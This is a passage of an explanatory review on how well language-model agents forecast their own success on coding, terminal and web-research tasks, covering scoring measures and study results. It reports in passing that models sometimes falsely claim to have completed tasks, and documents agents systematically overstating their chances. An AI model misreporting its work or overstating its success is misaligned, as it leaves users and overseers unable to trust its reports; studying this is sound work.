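# Overconfidence of language-model agents in forecasting their own task success

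## What an agent forecasts and how the forecast is scored

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command shell, a code editor or a web browser. People use agents to repair software, configure computers and find facts scattered across the web. An agent's success forecast is the probability it states that it will complete a task, and it can give one before starting, partway through or at the end. Accurate forecasts would let a user withhold tasks the agent will probably fail, stop a run that is unlikely to succeed, or pass doubtful work to a human reviewer. In recent experiments on coding, web research and other multi-step work, the forecasts have usually been too high and have only partly distinguished the tasks agents complete from those they fail.

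The common word for this result, overconfidence, covers two faults. An agent can expect to succeed more often than it does, and it can be unable to tell which of its tasks will fail. An agent may have either fault without the other, and the measures defined below assess them separately.

### Tasks with a definite outcome

Agents work in a loop. The model reads the task, writes a command, reads the output and writes the next command, until it declares the work finished or reaches its step limit. The full record of one attempt, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, is called a trajectory. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) allowed 70 tool calls for each software repair. A forecast made at the start of such a run therefore covers dozens of choices the agent has not yet made.

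For coding tasks, success means that the finished code passes tests the agent never sees. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the standard setup. Each task is based on a bug report or feature request that developers of a public Python project have already resolved. The agent gets the text of the request and the code from before the developers' fix, and edits that code. The graders then run two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes on the developers' fix, so it checks whether the agent solved the problem. The second group passes on both versions and checks whether the agent broke unrelated features. The attempt succeeds only if every test in both groups passes, so a partly correct fix scores zero. For web research tasks, the grader compares the agent's short final answer with an answer key.

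Five test sets supply most of the evidence:

- BigCodeBench has 1,140 Python problems, each of which the model answers with one function in a single reply, without tools.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 repair tasks from 12 Python projects, which professional developers screened for clear descriptions and fair tests.
- SWE-bench Pro, which Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SWE-Bench Pro*, has 1,865 longer tasks from 41 code repositories, with reference solutions that average 107 lines across 4.1 files.
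- BrowseComp has 1,266 web-research questions that are hard to answer but have short, easily checked answers, as *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains.
- Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks, each with its own isolated computing environment and test suite, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).

Grading errors affect every measure of overconfidence. A test suite that rejects a correct repair makes a justified forecast of 0.9 look like an error. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required a function name that the issue never mentioned. The flawed tasks make up 16% of the whole set, so faulty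 grading might account for about 16 points of an agent's apparent overconfidence there. The audit also found that leading models could reproduce parts of the official repairs from memory, which raises the success rate and makes overconfidence look smaller.

Deng and colleagues had tried to prevent unfair rejections in SWE-bench Pro by telling the agent which function and class names the tests expect, and in February 2026 OpenAI recommended their test set as the replacement. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a further audit. According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, the company judged almost 30% of the tests to be broken. In the extreme case, where every broken test rejected correct work, grading errors alone could produce a gap of nearly 30 points between forecast and result. Gaps of that size on SWE-bench Pro are therefore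 weaker evidence of overconfidence than they appear, but gaps of 50 points or more are hard to explain by grading errors alone.

### The definition of a success forecast

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define the quantity that an agent should be estimating as

P(agent succeeds on t | I)

where t is the task, the vertical bar means "given", and I is the information available at the moment of asking. They abbreviate it P(IS), for "probability that I succeed". Before the work starts, I may hold only the task description. Later it can include a partial trajectory, and at the end it can include the finished code. A task thus has no single correct forecast. A good forecaster's number should move as evidence comes in.

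The idea goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), who trained models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, without seeing a proposed answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question from the model and used the share that were correct as the true value of P(IK).

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A forecast of 0.7 is right if about seven in ten fresh attempts would succeed. But agent runs cost far more than trivia answers, and most experiments grade only one attempt per task. A single result can't show whether 0.7 was right for that task, so researchers score forecasts over many tasks together.

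*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) is an exception, with 32 attempts at every terminal task. On one task, the large model GLM-5.2 succeeded 29 times and the small model Qwen3.5-9B once, so the right forecasts were about 0.91 for GLM-5.2 and 0.03 for Qwen3.5-9B. Their actual forecasts were 0.96 and 0.18. A success forecast is about a particular agent on a particular task, and even a good estimate of how hard the task is for agents in general would be far off for at least one of these models.

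A model could score fairly well by forecasting from a question's general difficulty, without any information about its own abilities. Kadavath and colleagues checked for this with two models of equal size trained on different data, using only trivia questions that exactly one of them answered correctly. Each model gave an average P(IK) of 0.46 to 0.48 on the questions that only it got right, and 0.41 on those that only the other model got right. The forecasts therefore reflected each model's own abilities, but only slightly.

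A success forecast made before the work starts differs from confidence in an answer because the solution does not exist yet. Kadavath and colleagues measured confidence in an answer as P(True), the model's estimate of the probability that an answer it has already proposed is correct. After the agent submits its work, the two converge, because both estimate whether a finished piece of work will pass.

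Confidence that the next step is right also differs from confidence that the whole task will succeed. An agent may open the correct file and still be unlikely to complete a repair that spans four files. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, argues that the correctness of a single step is not well defined in long tasks, since many routes lead to a solution and several actions may be equally good. He therefore asks the agent, at each step, for the probability that the whole episode will end in success, given everything that has happened so far.

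Researchers obtain the forecast in different ways. Kadavath and colleagues mostly read it from an extra output trained for the purpose. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) predicts success from the model's internal activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text. Most work on agents instead uses verbalized confidence, the number the model writes when asked for it. This method works with commercial models because it needs no access to their internals, and it yields the number an ordinary user would get.

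### How researchers elicit a forecast

The simplest method is to ask the model for a forecast before it starts work. Suvarna and colleagues showed each model only the description of a terminal task. Barkan and colleagues did much the same with BigCodeBench. They told the model not to solve the problem, warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake, and asked for only a percentage. They also turned off hidden reasoning in the models that have it, because a model could use it to write the entire function before making its forecast.

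Kaddour and colleagues gave the forecaster more information. Their pre-execution agent can read the code repository, search it and inspect its history, but cannot run code or change files. They barred it from attempting solutions so that it would reason about the task and not anchor on a half-finished attempt of its own. On SWE-bench Verified, Barkan and colleagues first asked for a forecast after the agent's first tool call. All of these count as forecasts made at the outset, but the information I differs in each, and this alone may explain a difference of a few points between two studies.

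To get forecasts during the work, Barkan and colleagues asked again after every tool call and told the agent how many of its 70 calls it had used. When an agent finished early, they carried its last forecast forward to step 70, so their averages for late steps include many repeated forecasts. Kaddour and colleagues asked at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run. Hathidara had the agent attach a confidence from 0 to 100 to every action, and recorded 0.5 whenever the number was missing or garbled. This default can cause problems with weak models. In one of his comparisons, on a simulated shopping site, the untrained model wrote a usable number in only 8% of samples, so most of its recorded forecasts were the default value and were of little use for ranking.

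After the agent submitted its edits, Barkan and colleagues told it that tests would now run on the repository and asked how likely it was that the edits had resolved the issue. Kaddour and colleagues gave the task description and the proposed code change to a reviewer, which could explore the repository with the change already applied.

That reviewer was a separate agent running on the same underlying model, as were their forecasters at the earlier stages. Barkan and colleagues questioned the working agent itself. Using a separate agent lets the experimenter control exactly what the forecaster knows while holding the model's ability fixed, but that forecaster has no memory of what the working agent tried and why. The working agent has that memory, but the questioning becomes part of its job. Barkan and colleagues told their agents that the evaluation concerned the accuracy of their estimates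 and not their success at the task, though they also asked them to try their best. The success rates they report may therefore differ a little from those of agents working without that instruction.

Most of these questions ask whether the agent will resolve the issue or whether a code change is correct, but the grade depends on whether hidden tests pass. An agent that knew how often such tests reject sound repairs would have to lower its forecast for a reason that the question does not mention. Barkan and colleagues wrote their prompts to encourage careful estimates without telling the models to avoid overconfidence. The warning about costly mistakes also encourages caution, so any optimism in the BigCodeBench answers appeared despite the wording of the prompt.

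### Scoring ten forecasts

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and completes four. Its forecasts had been 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 for the tasks it completed, and 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 for the tasks it failed.

The overconfidence gap is the mean forecast minus the success rate. The ten forecasts average 0.75 and the success rate is 0.4, so the gap is +0.35. A negative gap would mean pessimism. The gap is the easiest measure to understand, but also the easiest to score well on by accident, because a forecast that is far too high on one task can cancel one that is far too low on another.

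Calibration is a stricter requirement. It holds when tasks with a forecast of 0.7 succeed about 70% of the time, tasks with a forecast of 0.9 succeed about 90% of the time, and so on along the scale. The expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on departures from it. One groups forecasts of similar size, takes the distance between the average forecast and the share of successes in each group, and averages the distances, weighting each group by its number of tasks. In the example the groups are simply the equal forecasts:

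| Forecast | Tasks | Successes | Share that succeeded | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.35, the same as the gap, because the agent was too optimistic in every group and no errors cancelled. ECE is never smaller than the size of the gap, and the two are equal whenever all the groups err in the same direction. This is why the two figures are nearly equal in the pre-execution results of Kaddour and colleagues.

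ECE is unreliable in small samples, and its value depends on how the forecasts are grouped. Kadavath and colleagues used ten groups with equal numbers of forecasts, while Hathidara used ten equal slices of the scale from 0 to 1. With 100 tasks in ten equal groups, each group holds only ten outcomes. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose tasks all had roughly even odds of success would still show an ECE of about 0.12 by chance, so small differences in ECE between agents tested on 100 tasks deserve little weight.

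The Brier score does not require grouping the forecasts. It is the mean of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and a lower score is better. The success with a forecast of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum of squares, and the failure with the same forecast adds 0.81. The squares for the ten tasks sum to 3.33, which gives a Brier score of 0.333.

The squares have a purpose. If a task has a true chance p of success and the agent states c, its expected Brier score on that task is

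p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The agent has no control over the first term. The second is zero only when c equals p, so the agent gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and the property makes the Brier score usable as a training reward. The plain distance between forecast and outcome does not have this property. With p at 0.4, the expected distance is 0.4 + 0.2c, which is smallest when the agent states 0. An agent trained to minimize distance would in this case learn to exaggerate its doubts.

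A Brier score is hard to interpret without a baseline. An agent that forecasts 0.5 for every task scores 0.25. If it instead always forecasts its overall success rate r, it scores r(1 − r), which is 0.24 in the example and would be 0.17 for an agent that succeeds 22% of the time. All three agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested scored worse than they would have by always forecasting their own success rate, both when they gave estimates before the work and when they gave them after it.

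Discrimination measures only whether successes received higher forecasts than failures. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. The success at 0.9 has the higher forecast in five of its pairs and ties in one, for 5.5 points. The two successes at 0.8 add 4.5 points each and the success at 0.7 adds 3. The total is 17.5 out of 24, or 0.73. Estimates of AUROC are also rough in small samples. On 100 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues report one value of 0.62 with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.75.

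Now change the forecasts and see which measures respond. The table compares the agent with three alternatives on the same ten tasks.

| Forecasts | Gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | +0.35 | 0.35 | 0.333 | 0.73 |
| The agent's own, minus 0.35 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 for every task | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for each success, 0.65 for each failure | +0.35 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 1 |

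Subtracting 0.35 from every forecast removes the optimism. The Brier score falls by the square of the gap, from 0.333 to about 0.21, but the AUROC does not change because the tasks stay in the same order. Some calibration error remains, because the tasks now forecast at 0.45 succeeded two times in three and those now at 0.25 never succeeded.

The constant forecast of 0.4 has no gap and an ECE of zero, so it is perfectly calibrated by the usual definition, but it contains no information about which task to attempt. The forecaster in the last row is exactly as optimistic as the original agent and separates successes from failures perfectly, yet its Brier score is worse than the constant's. A Brier score alone therefore cannot show whether an agent is too optimistic or poor at telling successes from failures.

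The two faults also need different remedies. Anyone who knows an agent's record can correct steady optimism by subtracting a fixed amount from its forecasts. Neither this nor any other rescaling that keeps the forecasts in order can improve discrimination, which requires the agent to have better information or better judgement. A user also needs discrimination to choose among tasks. Someone who accepted only the tasks that the original agent rated at 0.8 or higher would take on five and see three succeed, a rate of 60% compared with 40% overall. After the subtraction, a threshold of 0.45 selects the same five. The constant forecast gives every task the same rating, so it can't help the user choose among them.

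### Repeated attempts at the same task

When an agent tries each task several times, an AUROC over all the attempts can be misleading. Suppose it makes five attempts at an easy task, forecasts a 0.9 probability of success each time and succeeds four times. It then makes five attempts at a hard task, forecasts 0.3 each time and succeeds once. The AUROC over all ten attempts is 0.80, but only because the forecasts separate the easy task from the hard one. Between-task discrimination is perfect, while within-task discrimination, which compares only attempts at the same task, is 0.5, no better than chance.

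Between-task discrimination is enough for a user deciding which tasks to delegate. Deciding whether to stop a run and start again requires within-task discrimination, because the task stays the same and only the attempt changes.

If failing runs last longer than successful ones, late steps are more likely to belong to failures, so an agent that forecasts at every step could appear to predict its failures merely because its confidence falls over time. Hathidara found that step position and the length of the model's output, without its stated confidence, predicted success with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.86 in three simulated environments. He therefore also compares attempts at the same task at the same step. At the first step, all attempts start from the same observation, so their confidence can differ only because the model sampled different first actions.

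## Optimism before the work starts

Before an agent acts, it can base its forecast only on the task and on what the model has learned about its own abilities. Three experiments on coding and terminal work have compared such forecasts with results, and in all three, every model's average forecast was higher than its success rate. Where the researchers give exact figures, the gap ranges from 13 to 77 percentage points. The gap varies partly because the tasks differ in difficulty, and an agent that completes nearly every task cannot overestimate its success rate by much.

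### Forecasts from the task description alone

Barkan and colleagues ran the largest of the three experiments, on all 1,140 BigCodeBench problems, with models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. Each model estimated its chance of solving each problem and, in a separate exchange, wrote the function, which the researchers tested. Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt warned about costly mistakes.

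Switching off hidden reasoning kept the models from solving a problem before forecasting, but the prompt asked about "a single attempt" without mentioning that the model would have to work without hidden reasoning. GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which normally reason before they answer, may have forecast how they would do under their usual conditions, which would make them look more optimistic than they are. However, the Llama models, which have no hidden reasoning, were also overconfident.

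Barkan and colleagues ranked the models within each family by their average score on four tests of general capability. The gap between predicted and actual success rates shrank with every step up the ranking among the Claude models, but showed no trend among the GPT or Llama models. BigCodeBench is one of the four tests, so higher-ranked models will tend to solve more of its problems, which narrows the gap if their forecasts don't change. The lack of a trend in the GPT and Llama families therefore suggests that their forecasts rose by roughly as much as their success rates.

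Suvarna and colleagues measured success more precisely, using repeated attempts at each of a set of terminal tasks. They asked each model five times for its probability of completing a task and compared the average answer with the results of the attempts. The three models were GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters; Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion; and Tmax-9B, a version of the Qwen model with further training on terminal work. On TBLite, a set of 100 tasks that small models can partly manage, the gaps between forecasts and results were 13 points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B.

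Tmax-9B's extra training seems to have improved its forecasts as well as its work. It completed 55% of TBLite tasks, compared with 42% for the model it was trained from, yet its average forecast was about 3 points lower. Models that make the same forecast can perform very differently. On a task involving a websocket with token authentication, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%) and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

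Models that saw only the description also lacked information about which harness they would use. A harness is the program that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the output. In a separate comparison on TBLite, with three trials for each harness, GLM-5.2 averaged between 72.8% and 84.2% depending on the harness. Its mean forecast had been about 86%, so its gap would have nearly vanished with the best harness. Qwen3.5-9B dropped to 25% with its worst harness, which would have widened its gap to about 55 points. Part of the gap therefore reflects a mismatch between the model and its tools that the model could not have foreseen.

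### Forecasts after reading the code

An agent that has read only a bug report may be optimistic because it has not yet seen how complicated the code is. Kaddour and colleagues gave their forecasters a chance to examine the code. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark on which the leading models of the time completed between 23% and 44% of tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the 100 tasks as agents, in runs of up to about 15 minutes.

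The forecaster, a separate copy of the same model with read-only access to the unrepaired code, never saw the other copy's attempt.

Some of the reasoning was sensible. On a task in the web browser qutebrowser, one forecaster gave 45% and named as the biggest risk that the agent would need the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the browser engine underneath, with nowhere to look it up. The repair did fail. But the averages were far too high:

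- GPT-5.2-Codex completed 35% of the tasks, and its forecasts averaged 70%, a gap of +0.35.
- Claude Opus 4.5 completed 27% and forecast 64%, a gap of +0.37.
- Gemini 3 Pro completed 22% and forecast 99%, a gap of +0.77.

Gemini failed differently from the other two agents, by giving almost every task a forecast near 100%, so its forecasts barely distinguished between tasks. Kaddour and colleagues describe this as reluctance to express uncertainty. The other two agents lowered their forecasts for some tasks, but not nearly enough.

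Checking one model's forecast against the others would not have helped either. The three leading models' forecasts fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, and on those tasks the shared prediction was right only 13% of the time.

Kaddour and colleagues also counted confident mistakes in each direction, pooling all their methods, including reviews of finished work. For failed attempts, 62% of forecasts were 0.7 or higher, while for successful attempts, only 11% were below 0.3. Much of this gap follows from the high average forecasts, so it is not entirely separate evidence of bias. For example, an agent that forecast 0.75 for every attempt would produce figures of 100% and 0%.

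Claude and Gemini completed about a quarter of their tasks. If they could barely tell which tasks they would complete, well-calibrated forecasts would have been about 0.25 nearly every time. Most of their successes would then have had forecasts below 0.3, and almost none of their failures would have had forecasts above 0.7. This asymmetry is the opposite of the one observed.

### What 100 tasks can establish

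Kaddour and colleagues say that their sample of 100 tasks limits the precision of the figures for each model. The published scores are enough to calculate by how much. The variance of the errors (forecast minus outcome) is the Brier score minus the square of the gap. For GPT-5.2-Codex that is 0.33 − 0.35², or about 0.21, which gives a standard deviation of 0.46 and, over 100 tasks, a standard error of 0.046. The 95% interval for its gap runs from about +0.26 to +0.44.

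The intervals for the other two models are about as wide. All three gaps are well above zero. Gemini's is clearly larger than the other two, but the 2-point difference between Claude and GPT could easily be due to chance. On BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 problems, the same kind of error is at most about 3 points either way.

These intervals allow for luck in the choice of tasks and in the single attempt at each, but not for the faulty grading on SWE-bench Pro. If all the tests that OpenAI judged to be broken had rejected correct repairs, GPT-5.2-Codex would really have completed nearly 65% of the tasks, and its gap would shrink to around 5 points, which is within sampling error. Claude's gap would shrink to around 7 points, and Gemini's would still be 47 points. This extreme case is unlikely, since the agents would surely have failed many of those tasks under fair tests too. But the faulty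 grading still makes the size of the GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude gaps much less certain than the sampling error alone would suggest.

This problem can affect the terminal results less. GLM-5.2 completed 92% of the TBLite tasks at least once in 32 attempts, so at most 8% of the tasks can have tests that no solution passes. The tests might still reject some correct solutions and accept other correct ones, but impossible tests cannot account for Qwen3.5-9B's 38-point gap on the same tasks.

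### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Barkan et al. and Kaddour et al. both call the overconfidence they found systematic. The word is accurate in the sense that every model they tested overestimated its success on average. Neither experiment was set up to test the stronger claim that agents overrate themselves regardless of how difficult the work is.

A mean forecast cannot exceed 100%, so the overconfidence gap cannot exceed the failure rate. Gemini 3 Pro could have a gap of 77 points because it failed 78% of its tasks. Claude Fable 5, a stronger model from 2026, completes 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro and 95.5% of SWE-bench Verified. If it had forecast certain success on every task, its gaps would have been 19.7 and 4.5 points. A smaller gap in a newer generation of models therefore doesn't prove that they predict their own success more accurately.

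Task difficulty can also determine whether an uninformative forecast looks optimistic or pessimistic. Hathidara tested an untrained agent with 7 billion parameters in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In a check on 64 tasks, with the randomness in its word choice turned off, the agent gave a forecast of exactly 0.50 before its first step every time. It completed only about 20% of such tasks, so the gap between forecast and success rate was about +0.30. If it had completed 80%, the same forecast would have given a gap of −0.30, and the agent would have looked underconfident.

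One way to avoid the ceiling is to compare an agent's expected failures with its actual failures. The table shows this comparison for the experiments with published figures. The expected failures for the terminal tasks follow from the success rates and gaps that Suvarna and colleagues report. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the harder of their two test sets.

| Agent | Test set | Failures expected per 100 tasks | Actual failures per 100 tasks | Gap in points |
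|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 14 | 27 | 13 |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 23 | 45 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 20 | 58 | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 | 38 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 45 | 69 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 37 | 78 | 41 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | SWE-bench Pro | 30 | 65 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 36 | 73 | 37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Pro | 1 | 78 | 77 |

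Every agent except Gemini predicted between a third and two-thirds as many failures as it went on to have. An agent that predicted a 5% failure rate and failed 10% of the time would be off by only 5 points. That would look like good calibration on most charts, even though the agent would be underestimating its failures by a factor of two, as GLM-5.2 does on TBLite.

The terminal results show the effect of difficulty most clearly, because the same three models faced an easier and a harder set. All three lowered their forecasts on the harder set by nearly as much as their success rates fell. Tmax-9B's success rate, for example, fell by about 24 points and its mean forecast by about 22. The gaps between forecast and success rate grew by only 2 or 3 points, and each model predicted a larger share of its failures than it had on the easier set. Overconfidence therefore grew slightly with difficulty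 when measured by the gap, but shrank when measured by the share of failures predicted.

Task difficulty doesn't fully explain the gap. Tmax-9B failed more often on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than Qwen3.5-9B did on TBLite, but its gap was 14 points smaller.

People show a related pattern, the hard-easy effect, in which they are more overconfident on harder questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) calls regression to the mean the simplest explanation. When confidence is only loosely related to accuracy, estimates stay closer to the middle of the scale than the true chances of being right, so they are too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

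This could account for some of the optimism on SWE-bench Pro, where success rates are low, but not for GLM-5.2's optimism on TBLite. GLM-5.2 completed 73% of the tasks and forecast 86%, so its average forecast was further from 50% than its actual success rate was. Something else raises the forecasts, in addition to any failure to track task difficulty closely.

Outside agent work, at least one model slightly underestimated its own performance on average. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared twelve models' ratings of their own performance with their accuracy on a standard set of tasks and a hard one. On the standard set, the Claude model's confidence was 2.5 points below its accuracy, while the GPT model's was 11 points above and one small Qwen model's was 41 points above. A capable model near the top of the scale would be expected to be slightly underconfident on ordinary tasks, and this result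 is a reason not to assume that every model will be optimistic on every kind of work.

Comparing agents' forecasts on easy and hard tasks requires a difficulty rating that doesn't depend on those agents' own results, such as the time a human programmer needs or the results of models outside the comparison. Even a perfectly calibrated agent gives a 0.8 chance of success to many tasks that it then completes, so it will look pessimistic on any group of tasks picked for its successes and optimistic on any group picked for its failures. In the BigCodeBench data, for example, 271 problems were solved by every model in the original line-up and 193 by none. Treating these as the easy and hard problems would bias a comparison of those models' forecasts in this way.

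### Models released since July 2026

Nobody appears to have published advance forecasts for the leading commercial models released in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a wide range of tests but has no section on whether the model can predict its own success. It does report that the model falsely claims less often than its predecessors to have completed tasks. The terminal experiment dates from October 2026, but its strongest model, GLM-5.2, completed 62% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, while the best systems on the public leaderboard reached 87.4%.

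Some newer models have estimated their results after a run, which is a different task because they can inspect their work. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, each model read the log of its own run and forecast its score on hidden tests. Every model's average forecast was too high, by at least 13 points and by 40 for Gemini 4 Argon. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores on a programming benchmark by an average of 20 points, but the newer Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its own, typically by more than 10. If Opus 5 also underestimates its results on average before it starts, it would be the first agent in this literature to do so, but nobody seems to have published that test.

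## Telling tasks that will succeed from tasks that will fail

Correcting an agent's average optimism leaves its ranking of tasks unchanged. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits an S-shaped curve from stated probabilities to observed success rates, to the forecasts GPT-5.2-Codex gave when it reviewed finished repairs. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC, which measures how well the forecasts rank successes above failures, stayed at 0.58.

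An agent that ranks tasks this poorly can be calibrated only if it gives them all similar forecasts. If its AUROC is 0.58, its success rate is 35%, and its forecasts for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, almost all the corrected forecasts will fall between 23% and 49%. Those forecasts would be calibrated, but they would do little to help a user choose among tasks.

The same assumption gives a rough idea of what better discrimination is worth. Suppose an agent completes 35% of its tasks, and the user delegates only the half with the highest forecasts:

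| AUROC | Success rate on the delegated half |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 35% |
| 0.62 | 43% |
| 0.75 | 51% |
| 0.92 | 64% |
| 1.00 | 70% |

Even perfect forecasts can't do better than 70% here, because there are only 35 successes to fill every 50 places.

### AUROC of forecasts made in advance

Barkan and colleagues found that most models did better than chance at ranking the BigCodeBench problems they would solve above the ones they would fail. With 1,140 problems, the 95% interval around an AUROC is about ±0.03, so even a small advantage over 0.5 is detectable.

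More capable models were not generally better at telling tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. AUROC did not rise with capability among the Llama or GPT models. It appeared to rise among the Claude models, but it started low, and most of them still scored below several Llama and GPT models.

People may be no better than language models at telling which of their own attempts will succeed. Barkan and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which people and language models forecast their own performance on trivia and on interpreting hand-drawn pictures. The models typically discriminated as well as people or better, with AUROC values similar to those on BigCodeBench. Nobody has run this comparison on long coding tasks, where collecting human attempts would be far more expensive.

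Kaddour and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro on their 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Gemini's forecasts barely varied from task to task, so it was unlikely to score higher.

The 95% intervals are 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude. Both are compatible with no ability to tell successes from failures, and also with forecasts good enough to be useful. At the top of GPT's interval, delegating only the half of the tasks with the higher forecasts would raise the success rate from 35% to about 51%. We cannot tell from these data which of the two agents ranks tasks better. All three estimates are above 0.5, but they come from the same 100 tasks, so they do not confirm one another independently. Narrowing the GPT interval to ±0.05 would take about 550 tasks.

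A second measure supports the same reading. It ranks the tasks from highest forecast to lowest, calculates the success rate from the top of the list down to each task that succeeded, and averages those rates. GPT's advance forecasts scored 0.52, compared with about 0.35 for a random order. Gemini scored between 0.21 and 0.27 across all the ways of asking, compared with about 0.22 for a random order.

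Both experiments graded only one attempt per task for each model, so these figures measure between-task discrimination alone.

### Three reasons a forecast can rank well

An AUROC is harder to interpret when an agent states its confidence at every step and tries each task several times. Hathidara lists three unrelated reasons why a step's confidence might rank correctly: the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the attempt is near its end. To separate these reasons, he labels each step with the outcome of its whole attempt and computes four versions of the AUROC, which differ in the confidence they use and the pairs of steps they compare.

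- **Pooled AUROC** compares every successful step with every failed step, whatever the task or the step number. All three reasons can raise it.
- **Between-task AUROC** first replaces each step's confidence with the average for its task. Steps from the same task then tie, so only differences between tasks can move the result away from 0.5.
- **Within-task AUROC** compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and averages the results over tasks. Task difficulty cancels out, but position in the episode can still contribute.
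- **Depth-matched within-task AUROC** also requires the two steps to have the same number, which leaves only the quality of the attempt.

A step's position matters when AUROC is calculated across steps, because successful agents stop early. If one attempt succeeds in 10 steps, another fails after 50, and the confidence at each step is minus the step number, then 40 of the 50 steps in the failed attempt get lower confidence than every step in the successful one. The AUROC is 0.90, although the confidence scores contain no information about what happened in either attempt.

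The real data follow this pattern. Hathidara's untrained 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 20% of its attempts in ALFWorld, but only 5.7% of its steps came from successful attempts. Its failed attempts must therefore have been about four times as long, on average, as its successful ones. The table gives its results on 128 tasks, with the score based on step number for comparison.

| Comparison | Stated confidence, first three steps | Stated confidence, all steps | Step number alone, all steps |
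|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.689 | 0.740 | 0.817 |
| Between-task | 0.825 | 0.884 | not reported |
| Within-task | 0.606 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Depth-matched within-task | not reported | 0.633 | 0.5 by definition |

Across all steps, the step number predicts success better than the agent's confidence does, even within a single task. In the first three steps, the step number does not predict success (pooled AUROC 0.499), because long and short attempts contribute the same steps. Hathidara therefore relies on these early steps, where the agent's confidence has to reflect something other than the step number.

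The early between-task figure of 0.825 is much higher than anything Kaddour and colleagues found, but it is not quite an advance forecast, because the agent began to distinguish the tasks after it saw the results of its first actions. At the first step, before any feedback, the pooled AUROC was only 0.562. Averaging confidence over several steps and attempts also raises the between-task figure. When Hathidara scored each attempt by its average confidence over the first three steps, the pooled AUROC was 0.798, which is closer to what a user with one run would get.

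The untrained agent's confidence is still useful for choosing tasks. Its success rate was 56% on the quarter of tasks where it was most confident, compared with 20% overall.

Evidence that the agent can recognize a good attempt is much weaker. The early within-task figure of 0.606 has an interval from 0.515 to 0.696 and rests on only 20 tasks, because a task counts only if the agent completed it at least once and failed it at least once. On the 45 tasks set aside for training, the same untrained agent scored 0.677. But a larger, 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.456 in ALFWorld, and the 7-billion-parameter agent scored 0.476 in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. Both intervals include 0.5. The larger model ranked tasks as well as the smaller one, with an early between-task AUROC of 0.830, so a model that ranks tasks well may not be able to recognize a good attempt.

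### Hard tasks and bad runs in coding

Two studies from late 2026 make the same separation for coding agents, on far more runs. Their predictors are separate programs that read the record of a run and estimate whether it will fail. The results measure how much of a good AUROC can come from task difficulty alone, and how much information about failure the early part of a run contains. They don't measure how well an agent knows its own abilities, because the agents state no probability.

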